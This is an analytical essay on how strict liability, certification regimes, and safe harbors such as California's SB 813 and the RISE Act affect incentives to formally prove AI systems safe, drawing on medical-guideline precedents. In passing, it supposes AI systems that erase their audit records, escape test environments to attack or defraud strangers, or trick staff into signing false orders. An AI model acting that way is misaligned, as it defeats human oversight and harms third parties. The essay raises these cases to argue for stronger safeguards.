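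Aguirre would also make liability joint and several, so that victims could recover the full amount from any responsible party, leaving the parties to settle their shares among themselves. Liability would cover the system's creators, providers and hosts, but not its end users. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that explains his reasons for the regime, he argues that fault-based liability is inadequate because fault is hard to trace in complex systems with many contributors. He also expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to the companies.

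Joint and several liability partly solves the problem of the judgment-proof developer. The developer in the earlier example, with $1 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $50 billion in harm, had no reason to buy a $2 million proof. If a cloud company with $300 billion in assets hosted the system, victims could collect the other $49 billion from the host, giving it an expected loss of $49 million a year. The proof would cut that loss by 60 percent, or about $29 million a year, so the host would gain by paying for the proof itself or by refusing to run the system without one.

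### The ways out of strict liability

Appendix C would return a system to ordinary liability, which in the United States is based on fault, if it falls under one or more of these descriptions:

- It uses relatively little computing power. The threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps that Aguirre proposes for all AI, so at most 10²⁶ operations for training and 10¹⁹ operations per second for running the system.
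- It is weak, which means roughly that it performs below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks for which its developers specifically designed and trained it.
- It is passive, so that even after modest modification it has little ability to act or to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement.
- It comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

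The developer claims an exemption by preparing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system meets the condition. A government agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, must approve the safety case. For the exemption based on computing power, the developer needs only credible estimates of the total computation used in training and the maximum rate of computation in operation.

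Only the last item on the list mentions proof, and even there it is optional. A system qualifies if it is "provably safe, or a risk analysis indicates a negligible level of expected harm". Since nobody can prove that a large general model is safe, developers using this exemption today would have to rely on a risk analysis. Many would probably find it easier to change the product. The bookkeeping firm could limit its agent to a few accounting tasks or have an employee approve every payment. Aguirre would welcome this, because he wants companies to build narrower or weaker systems and not to build AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

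Today's proofs could still help with another of the exemptions. A developer could try to show that its agent was passive by proving that the software around the model releases no payment without a valid approval from an employee, though the model itself would remain unverified. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because users could run it without the surrounding software. Aguirre says risk assessments should assume people will remove any guardrail they can from widely available models.

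### How much the exemption adds

Aguirre's exemption is weaker than immunity because the developer can still be sued for negligence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's system causes $100 million of expected harm a year. The developer would pay for all of it under strict liability, but for only a quarter under a fault-based rule, because victims couldn't prove negligence for the rest. A good proof reduces the harm to $10 million, which saves the developer $90 million under strict liability even without the exemption. The exemption then saves another $7.5 million by reducing the remaining bill to $2.5 million. Most of the incentive to produce the proof therefore comes from strict liability.

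Like complete relief, the exemption is worth most to a developer that has removed the least risk. If an auditor mistakenly approved a safety case for safeguards that remove only 10 percent of the harm, the exemption would save the developer $67.5 million, nine times what it adds to the value of the good proof.

A commentary published by LawAI defends strict liability on related grounds, saying it only makes developers "pay for the harm they cause". A developer whose system is safe has little to pay. The commentary also argues that AI companies should ask how to make their systems safe, not which boxes to check to avoid a regulator's penalty. A safe harbor that depends on an approved document could encourage that box-checking.

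There are still reasons to offer the exemption. Aguirre considers AGI abnormally dangerous when it lacks a safety case, so he thinks a developer with a good one no longer belongs under strict liability. He also expects that having to claim an exemption will make developers keep records and disclose more about their systems. Advance approval might also reassure investors and insurers, who cannot easily tell whether a proof covers the important risks.

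The exemption would take longer to set up than the liability. Aguirre argues that a legislature could clarify the liability immediately, without detailed technical standards, because developers are already liable for damages they cause. But he leaves it to groups of companies, working with government agencies and nonprofits, to define the terms and decide how regulators should grant exemptions. Until they finish, a developer can't know whether a particular proof will qualify.

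Aguirre himself writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks from a new technology. He sees it as a measure governments could introduce quickly while they build a licensing system, and he expects compliance with the new regulations to become the safe harbor. Under that system, the developer of an AGI would need an approved safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. Systems above the computing caps would be illegal, although Aguirre suggests that governments could raise the caps if safety reached, for example, "the level of provable safety guarantees". That would give developers who wanted to build larger systems a much stronger reason to work on proofs than the exemption from strict liability does.

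### What became of the exemption

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for American states, and neither exempts a system that its developer has proven safe. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of a frontier AI model abnormally dangerous. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year.

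The bill's definitions keep some of Aguirre's exemptions. The bill applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, although it puts that figure in brackets for each state to decide. It exempts models built and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained setting, and models incapable of causing a catastrophe. It has no exemption for passive systems.

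It would rarely help a developer to argue in court that its model provably cannot cause a catastrophe and so falls outside the definition of a frontier model. Victims sue after the harm has happened, and if the model caused it, either an assumption behind the proof was false or the proof covered the wrong property. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the bill's finding that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from such models.

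The ARCH Act would still reward a proof that prevented catastrophes, because the developer would have fewer to pay for. But a catastrophe may cost more than the developer can pay. The bill makes the developers who contributed to a model jointly and severally liable, but exempts independent cloud hosts and deployers and doesn't require anyone to carry insurance. The cloud company in the example above would therefore lose its reason to pay for the proof.

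The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms as well, and it makes distributors and deployers jointly liable with developers when a defective model causes harm. It directs courts to consider several factors, including testing, when deciding whether a model is defective. For an AI system that operates autonomously within a limited domain, one factor is whether its designers specified its operating limits and safety constraints and combined them with monitoring and a way to halt it. A formal specification would fit this description well. Under the bill, complying with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice does not by itself defeat liability.

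A developer could presumably offer a proof as evidence under this bill, but the court would decide how much weight to give it. If the court followed the risk-utility test that Hyperdimensional describes for design defects, the proof might help show that the design was reasonably safe. This is the weakest form of relief, but it is harder to abuse, because a trivial proof would not persuade a court that had heard how the accident happened.

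### Omohundro's case against relying on liability

Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, thinks liability can work for today's AI but will fail against AGI. In *Regulating AGI* (2025), he argues that a sufficiently capable system could break into the computers that hold its audit records and erase the evidence of its actions. Victims may also be unable to identify a defendant. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can modify one on inexpensive hardware and use it anonymously. Even when investigators can trace the harm, compensation comes only after it has happened.

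His alternative is the "provable contract", a rule written in a formal language such as Lean and enforced by a small program between the AI and whatever it acts on. The AI must submit each action with a proof that the action obeys the rule, and the program carries out the action only if the proof is valid. People need to trust the rule, the proof checker and the hardware that runs the checker, but not the AI.

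For the bookkeeping agent, a provable contract might allow a payment only if it matches a purchase order the client has digitally signed and keeps the day's total below $50,000. This would block many forged invoices, whereas liability would only compensate the victims. It would not block a payment if the agent had tricked the client's staff into signing a false order. The AI wouldn't need to write a proof for a rule this simple, because an ordinary program could check the signature and add up the payments. Proofs become useful when compliance is hard to check directly, for example when the agent tries to install new software.

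Omohundro wrote in 2025 that AI systems were only beginning to be able to write such proofs. The xv6 proof, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote with the help of AI agents, shows that these systems have since improved a great deal.

Writing the rules is a much larger task. Omohundro concedes that it will take "enormous effort" to formalize safety constraints for fields such as engineering and economics. He hopes AI will translate existing manuals and textbooks, and reports that formal versions are typically four to ten times as long as the originals. At that rate, a 300-page safety manual would become 1,200 to 3,000 pages of formal text, and someone would have to confirm that it meant the same thing as the original.

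*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that this probably won't work for physical systems at all. Today's drones do not come with proofs that they cannot crash or hurt anyone, and according to the paper, such proofs would be so valuable that well-known examples would already exist if they were remotely practical. This argument is weaker now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, since some useful proofs may have been missing only because they took too much work. But a proof that a drone is safe also needs an accurate model of wind, worn motors and people who walk under the drone, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide one.

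Provable contracts also have the weakness that Omohundro finds in liability, because a person who runs a modified model on a private computer can bypass any checker the developer installed. Omohundro proposes controlling the places where AI systems act. For example, social media sites could require a reliable record of origin for any AI content that people post, and drone makers could block control by AI systems that lack such a record. But he acknowledges that these records would also let courts assign liability, so this part of his plan would repair the legal system he expects to fail.

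The companies that run those services would need a reason to install the checkers, and liability could provide one. A drone maker that had to pay for harm caused by any AI flying its drones would want a checker between the AI and the drones. Victims would also need liability to get compensation when a provable contract's rule mistakenly allowed a harmful action. Omohundro accepts that provable contracts must be integrated with the legal system, and an obvious way to do so would be to make whoever operates a checker responsible for the actions the checker allows.

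## Immunity for certification or disclosure: California's SB 813 and the RISE Act

Wood and Aguirre both made relief conditional on something hard to produce. Legislators have mostly set easier conditions, such as a certificate from a private auditor or published documents. Their bills matter for formal verification because a firm that can get relief by meeting one of these easier conditions has little reason to pay for a proof.

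Dean Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies certify AI developers, who would get protection from some lawsuits in return. He built on the idea of "regulatory markets" from legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In such a market, the government licenses several private regulators, and companies choose among them.

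### Ball's trade

Ball compares AI models to telephone networks and electricity. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a developer should have similar protection when a customer misuses its model. Liability often depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Ball argues that because people use intelligence for everything, the developer of a human-level AI could have foreseen almost any misuse. He also objects to leaving the first safety standards to judges and juries with no expertise in AI. He cites estimates that about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury program.

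In his alternative, a government commission licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer may apply to any of them. The body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, then audits it once a year. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that others cause by misusing its models. The body can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying, and the commission periodically audits the bodies and renews their licenses.

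The protection would mainly shield a developer from claims of ordinary negligence, for example when its safeguards were somewhat worse than reasonable and a customer used the model to commit fraud. It would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover the developer's own use of its models, so if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding strangers, the victims could still sue. People could also still bring claims under statutes such as civil rights law.

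Ball also suggests weaker versions. The shield might apply only to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that figure, developers might get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all. A legislature could also replace the whole shield with a presumption, though he expects some developers would then decline to take part.

His examples of what such a regime could encourage include checking training data for security problems, monitoring how customers use a model, and making the model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. He doesn't list formal proof, and he doubts that researchers will ever solve the problem of controlling AI systems "perfectly". But each private body would choose its own standards, so one could specialize in proofs. It would have to attract developers who could get the same legal protection from a rival that required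 less.

### Safeguards against lax certifiers

Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient body. His main safeguard applies when a certified developer's model causes a major harm. If the commission finds that the body that certified the developer was negligent, it can revoke the body's license, and every developer the body certified loses its protection. Ball hopes this will make developers avoid bodies with a reputation for leniency. He also suggests making the bodies' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff may come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards.

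Collective punishment deters developers from choosing a lax certifying body only if they expect to lose more from a revoked license than they save on compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lax body saves each client $3 million a year in compliance costs, and that each year there is a 2 percent chance that the body loses its license because of another client's accident. If losing the liability shield would cost a developer $50 million, its expected loss is $1 million a year, so the lax body is still the better choice. The threat works only if losing the shield would cost more than $150 million. It also becomes less credible as a body grows, because revoking the license of a body that certified most of the industry would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the sanction a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

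### How SB 813 lost its shield

State senator Jerry McNerney brought the idea to California in SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill began as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. By 26 March 2025, McNerney had replaced that text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private certifiers. Later drafts call these certifiers, which assess the risks of AI systems, independent verification organizations (IVOs).

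The March text went further than Ball's proposal by making certification an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, whether or not a customer had misused the model. The only exception was intentional misconduct, so a reckless developer would have kept its protection.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity" and noted that it would protect deployers as well as developers. In its example, a company buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis added that deployers would have an incentive not to check a certified product for dangers, since what they learned might later help show intent.

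The analysis also found the oversight weak. The attorney general would have to designate at least one certifier, could not modify a certifier's plan, and would rely on certifiers to audit their own independence. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a few organizations to qualify and named itself as one of them.

Both the likely defendants and the lawyers for likely plaintiffs opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined, and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies and worried that the certifiers would exclude industry's views. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider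 whether a company had met a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standard turned out to be bad. A coalition of advocacy groups argued that if an armed AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger plane, a certified developer would owe nothing.

The bill had supporters besides Fathom. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent specialists could keep standards up to date more easily than an agency. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the predictability of a voluntary system but urged legislators to be careful about who would certify.

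At the committee's hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the 1 May version gave a certified developer only a rebuttable presumption that it had exercised reasonable care. It gave deployers no protection. An injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Such a presumption would change little in a negligence case, because the injured person already has to prove that the developer took too little care.

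The version of 5 January 2026 removed the presumption and put a new state commission in charge of designating IVOs. TechNet still objected, complaining in a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The criticism was fair, since certification no longer offered any legal benefit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the bill by then. The Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7.

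The bill regained a modest benefit in the Assembly that summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that, for the 1 July hearing, McNerney accepted an amendment making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Legislators later dropped the commission and a planned two-tier system of standards but kept this clause.

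| Version | What certification or an audit would do in court | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Defeat the claim, except for intentional misconduct | Developers and deployers |
| 1 May 2025 | Create a presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome | Developers |
| 5 January 2026 | Nothing specified | Nobody |
| 9 September 2026 (signed) | Count as relevant but not conclusive | Either side in a lawsuit |

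### The law California signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January and is the first law of its kind in the United States, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they can lose the designation.

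Applicants must describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their expertise and their independence from the companies they assess, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and conflicts of interest.

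The law states that a company may develop or deploy AI in California without hiring an IVO, and that failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. It drops the liability shield, which was the main reason to join Ball's scheme.

### What a proof would gain in a California court

The clause on lawsuits applies to "an audit" performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter". A deployer with a formal proof would still need an audit, from an auditor whose approved standard included checking proofs. An IVO may propose formal verification as one of its methods, and the working groups could recommend it. But the agency has not yet identified any standards, and the deadline for its first tasks is more than a year away.

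Even then, the benefit would be small. A court can already hear relevant evidence that a firm took care, including a proof explained by an expert witness. The Consumer Attorneys made this argument against the original bill, and the signed clause mostly writes their position into law. The clause may save the firm an argument over whether the jury should hear about the audit.

The clause could also hurt the firm, because it makes an audit relevant whether or not the firm passed. Suppose an auditor confirms the bookkeeping firm's proof that its agent can write to only one folder, but the same report warns that the agent sometimes invents invoices. A client that later pays an invented invoice could use the report to show that the firm knew about the danger.

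The firm would need the clause mainly in lawsuits over forged invoices and other failures that the proof does not prevent. In those cases, a proof about folders would be little evidence of whether the firm had been careful. The clause therefore adds almost nothing to the proof's value, and the firm still won't buy it for $150,000. A broad audit of invoices, folders and staff training might help the firm more in court, although its findings would be less certain than a proof.

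### Immunity for publishing documents

The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would reward disclosure without requiring an audit. It covers AI products that "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve their clients. Clients could not sue a developer over errors in its product if the developer had published a model card and a model specification and told professionals about the product's known limitations.

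A model card summarizes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how well it performs. The RISE Act's model specification describes how the developer intends the model to behave. It can be written in ordinary English rather than the formal language a proof requires, and the developer does not have to prove that the model follows it.

The RISE Act's immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer could also lose it by failing to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product can fail. The developer could leave trade secrets out of the documents only if the secrets had no bearing on safety. Congress has not passed the bill.

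The RISE Act is less drastic than SB 813's first version because it would leave the professional liable. If a licensed accountant used an AI product that misstated a client's income, the client could still sue the accountant for malpractice. Accountants might then prefer products with safety proofs, and the published documents could help find them. But an accountant has little power to make a large developer produce a proof, and the developer would no longer save anything on these claims by producing one.

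Illinois's SB 3444 (2026) offered a similar trade for much larger harms. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters, such as the deaths of 100 or more people, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 instead. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

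Connecticut has kept closer to Ball's idea. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil describes a pilot program there in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. If audits become compulsory, legislators will no longer need to offer liability relief to encourage them, and could reserve it for firms that do more.

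### Why firms would choose the cheaper condition

Suppose a legislature gave the same complete relief from liability to firms that published documents, passed an audit or supplied a proof. The bookkeeping firm again has an expected liability of $200,000 a year, but a proof now costs it only $100,000 a year. The costs of the other two options, and the assumption that an audit prevents 15 percent of the losses, are also invented.

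| Condition | Yearly cost | Liability it prevents | Net gain without relief | Net gain with complete relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | $10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 | +$190,000 |
| Audit | $40,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 | +$160,000 |
| Proof | $100,000 | $120,000 | +$20,000 | +$100,000 |

Without relief, the proof is the only one of the three worth buying. With relief, the firm does best by publishing documents. It then owes nothing for any accident, so adding the proof would save it nothing more. A law meant to encourage safety would therefore lead the firm to drop a proof it would otherwise have bought. Its clients' expected losses would rise from $80,000 to $200,000 a year, and the clients would bear all of them.

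As with the trivial proof in the earlier example, the firm picks whichever qualifying precaution costs least, however little harm it prevents.

A legislature could respond by giving the proof more relief than the audit. Suppose a proof still brought complete relief, while a firm with an audit had to pay a fraction r of its remaining liability. The audit prevents $30,000 of the $200,000, so its net value to the firm would be

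$200,000 − r × $170,000 − $40,000

This is less than the $100,000 the firm gains from the proof only if r is greater than about 0.35, meaning that an audited firm remains liable for more than about a third of the harm the audit doesn't prevent. SB 813's original defense would have failed this test because it set r at or near zero. The signed version passes because a clause that only makes an audit relevant probably leaves r close to one. But California offers no extra benefit for a proof, so the firm would still choose based on the harm each precaution prevents.

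Ball's narrower shield would still give developers some reason to produce proofs. It covers misuse by customers, so a developer would remain liable if its own agent broke out of a test environment and attacked a stranger's computers. A proof that the test environment confines the agent would keep its full value to the developer. The shield would mainly discourage proofs about safeguards against misuse, such as a program that checks whether a user has permission to send a payment.

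### Who chooses the referee

Weil's objection would apply even if every IVO started with high standards. Under most of the proposals, he argues, developers would choose and pay the IVOs that assess them, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. He compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when securities issuers could shop around for a favorable rating. A liability shield makes the problem worse because it replaces developers' broad incentive to reduce risk with an incentive to do whatever earns the shield.

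Weil wrote in July, when he believed SB 813 had failed for the session. The version Newsom signed has no liability shield, so Weil's objection to immunity no longer applies. It still lets companies choose and pay their IVOs. The law bans payment that depends on the result, which rules out the crudest conflict of interest, but a company that dislikes this year's assessment can hire a different IVO next year.

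Defenders of this approach point to the government's power to revoke licenses. Weil replies that the government would be using IVOs because it lacks technical expertise, and that it would need much of that expertise to judge whether they are too lenient. This objection is serious but perhaps not decisive, because an agency could compare the results of several IVOs on the same AI model, or investigate after an accident, without being able to assess every model itself.

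The defenders' favorite example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private company whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, yet people trust the mark. Weil answers that UL earned its reputation while it worked for fire insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes. He thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test. But a cyberattack by an AI system may hurt people who never bought anything from its developer.

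Fathom has offered other comparisons, including the board that writes American accounting standards and the LEED certificates for environmentally friendly buildings. The accounting board is not a close match because it writes standards but leaves auditing to others. LEED is closer, since a building's owner applies for the certificate, but it does not protect the owner from a lawsuit if the building collapses.

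Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and have insurers assess the risks, since insurers would pay for their own mistakes. He accepts that this would not work for the most extreme catastrophes, which no insurer could cover. Another option is to keep IVOs but change who pays them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government funding, or a common fund, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. If the fund also assigned the evaluators, developers could no longer shop for a lenient one.

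Proofs would reduce the referee problem because a proof checker returns the same result whoever pays for it, and a rival or a government agency can rerun it. A lenient IVO could not easily pass off an invalid proof as valid. But developers could still shop around for an IVO that would judge their specification and its assumptions favorably. The bookkeeping firm might look for one willing to treat its theorem about folders as evidence that the whole agent is safe. The agency could prevent this by setting minimum specifications, but writing them would require the kind of expertise that Weil doubts governments have.

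## Safe harbors already tried: medical guidelines and cybersecurity laws

California's law is too new to show how companies respond to a small legal benefit, but there is older evidence from medicine. In the early 1990s, several American states let doctors defend malpractice suits by showing that they had followed an approved guideline. Since 2018, some states have offered similar legal protection to companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. These laws reward following written practices rather than proving safety, but they help show whether safe harbors change the outcome of lawsuits and whether they change what people do before anyone sues.

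### Maine's experiment

A 1990 Maine law let doctors in four specialties use compliance with certain guidelines as an affirmative defense. The legislature wanted to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Maine’s Medical Liability Demonstration Project* (2011) describes the project's history. Its author, Gordon Smith, was an executive of the state medical association, which helped run the project.

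One guideline covered neck X-rays. Emergency doctors usually X-rayed a crash victim's neck before removing the protective collar, although studies had shown that a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs almost never has a fracture. The guideline listed the signs that called for an X-ray. If a patient had none of them and the doctor skipped the X-ray, the doctor could cite the guideline if the patient later sued.

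The state's licensing boards adopted the guidelines as regulations, which took effect in January 1992. According to *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, a doctor could therefore use them to establish the standard of care without an expert witness. But a patient could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence of negligence unless the doctor had introduced the guideline first.

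The project could start in a specialty only if at least half its doctors joined. GAO found that 87 percent of eligible radiologists and 92 percent of eligible emergency physicians had joined by the first day. *Evaluation of Options for Medical Malpractice System Reform* (Mello and Kachalia, 2010) gives a lower figure of 58 percent for anesthesiologists, which would still have been enough. Many doctors joined even though a leading malpractice insurer had sent them warnings from its lawyers. One lawyer predicted "check-list litigation", in which a missed step would count as negligence.

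These doctors gave up little by joining. In a survey that GAO cites, the most common reason for taking part, given by 15 percent, was that the guidelines were reasonable, were good medicine or required no change in practice. Another 13 percent hoped to reduce their risk of being sued. Doctors held two-thirds of the seats on the committees that chose the guidelines, and the committees avoided any that required expensive technology. An industry committee that avoided expensive requirements for software would leave out most formal proofs.

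Maine's high participation is therefore weak evidence of how many would join a safe harbor with a burdensome condition. Participation can be low even when the condition is easy to meet. Florida began a similar project for cesarean deliveries in 1994, and only 20 percent of obstetricians joined.

### Why nobody used the defense in court

According to Smith, no doctor used the defense in a Maine court over the next eight years, and the state let the project expire. Mello and Kachalia cite a state evaluation that found a doctor had invoked a guideline in one claim during the first five years. Both accounts could be right, because malpractice claims in Maine go to a screening panel before trial, and doctors could raise the defense there.

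Smith blames the project's narrow scope for the defense going unused in Maine. He estimates that the guidelines affected no more than 1 or 2 percent of cases in the state. Emergency medicine had just two guidelines, one on neck X-rays and one on transfers between hospitals. A defense could also go unused because it succeeded, since if it were strong enough, patients' lawyers would turn down cases in which the doctor had followed a guideline, but Smith doesn't claim this happened in Maine.

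Smith also reports that the lawyers who would have had to use the defense were reluctant to do so. They doubted that anyone could write a guideline broad enough for the profession to accept and narrow enough to fit a particular lawsuit. They preferred to present the doctor to a jury as a thoughtful practitioner, and feared that a guideline would suggest medicine by checklist. They also weren't eager to argue an untested statute all the way to the state supreme court. Smith had said in 1995 that the insurer and the defense lawyer, not the doctor, decide whether to raise such a defense.

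A firm with a formal proof could have the same problem. The bookkeeping firm might pay for its proof partly to gain a statutory defense, but its liability insurer would normally choose the lawyer and direct the case. The lawyer might prefer to call an engineer to describe the firm's precautions rather than explain a proof checker to a jury. A firm that expects this will value the defense at less than it seems to be worth under the statute.

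In 1992, Minnesota's legislature created a stronger safe harbor by allowing a state commissioner to approve guidelines that would serve as an absolute defense in malpractice cases. According to Mello and Kachalia, Minnesota did not renew the program, and its law now bars litigants from introducing guidelines issued by a "review organization" as evidence in such cases.

### How many claims a guideline would decide

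Allen Kachalia and colleagues later estimated what a broader safe harbor might do in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014). They reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims from Oregon, dating from 2002 to 2009, and asked how each would have ended if the state had protected doctors who followed designated guidelines. The outcome would have changed in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of the claims, or about three.

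Medical guidelines often don't address what the patient and doctor are arguing about. For example, a guideline on when to operate would not settle a dispute in which the patient agrees that the surgeon was right to operate but claims that the surgeon cut the wrong vessel.

The bookkeeping firm has an expected liability of $200,000 a year. If a defense helped it equally rarely, winning it an extra 1 percent of its claims, the firm would save only about $2,000 a year, assuming those claims were of average size. A proof could save it more or less, depending on how the statute defined the protected claims. But the Oregon study suggests that a legislature should check its definition against real claims before it promises firms much relief.

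Because the study started with claims that patients had filed, it couldn't measure how many claims a safe harbor would have discouraged or how doctors would have changed their practice. Kachalia and colleagues thought the larger benefit might come from changes in practice, because a doctor who follows a good guideline to gain legal protection may avoid injuring the patient.

### Whether doctors changed what they did

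The best test of that idea is a federal evaluation of Maine's project, which Mello and Kachalia summarize. Researchers compared obstetric care in the four years after the project began with care in the previous five years, and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Cesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell at least as much in the comparison groups, so the project probably wasn't the cause. Doctors in all the groups also became more likely to follow the guideline on fetal distress, but participants improved significantly more than the others. The evaluation did not examine whether this led to healthier babies.

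Only one in five doctors said the project had led them to change their practice, and many said they already followed the guidelines. Just 38 percent thought it had reduced their malpractice risk. Maine's insurance superintendent had predicted that the project would lower malpractice premiums by 0.5 percent, but the state's insurance bureau later reported that it could not tell whether premiums had changed.

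GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) could not establish an effect on defensive medicine either, partly because the state's main malpractice insurer kept its records in six incompatible systems. To learn whether a safe harbor for proofs worked, a legislature would have to arrange for insurers to collect comparable data before the law took effect.

A few doctors in GAO's earlier interviews did report benefits. Two anesthesiologists said the guidelines gave them the confidence to refuse unnecessary tests before surgery. Another doctor said they had motivated his hospital to buy the technology it needed to comply, which is the kind of spending a safe harbor for proofs would be meant to encourage. However, GAO spoke to only a few participants, whose names came from a state licensing board, and did not treat them as a representative sample.

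### A larger effect from changing the standard itself

Michael Frakes found a much larger effect from a different legal change. Courts in many states used to judge doctors by the customs of their own area, but over time many of those states switched to a national standard. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Frakes compared medical practice before and after the switch and estimated that it closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national rate.

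Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors perform a procedure on 20 of every 100 eligible patients nationally and on 30 of every 100 in one state. After the state adopts the national standard, Frakes's estimate implies that the gap of 10 would shrink to between 5 and 7, so the state's rate would fall to between 25 and 27. In a state that started below the national rate, the rate would rise instead.

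These results do not show that care improved, since the national rate might itself be too high or too low. Some of the change could also come from different doctors moving in. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* investigates whether states attract doctors whose training matches the kind of medicine their courts favor. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that doctors ignore malpractice law. Frakes argues in *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* that scholars have been too quick to accept that view.

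The switch differed from Maine's project in ways that may explain why it had a larger effect. It applied to whole fields of medicine, not 20 or so conditions and procedures. Doctors did not have to enroll, and a defense lawyer could not avoid the new standard by leaving it out of the case. It could also count against a doctor who ignored national practice, whereas Maine's guidelines could only help doctors. If the same is true of software, a court ruling that careful firms prove certain components correct would encourage verification more than an optional defense would. However, doctors could meet the national standard by copying what doctors elsewhere were already doing, while software firms have no comparable custom of proving their products correct.

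### What courts make of following the custom

A court can decide that an entire industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. He wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A client injured by an AI agent could make the same argument about a missing proof once proofs of sandboxes are cheap and common enough to count as available.

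*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) explains that professional standards determine negligence in medicine, while in most industries the jury may decide that the usual practice isn't good enough. Hall defends a provision in a new Restatement of medical malpractice law, which the American Law Institute, a private body that writes guides for courts, approved in 2024. The provision lets a jury find that a doctor was not negligent based on evidence that the doctor followed an authoritative guideline. Hall says this is not a safe harbor because the patient can still challenge that evidence.

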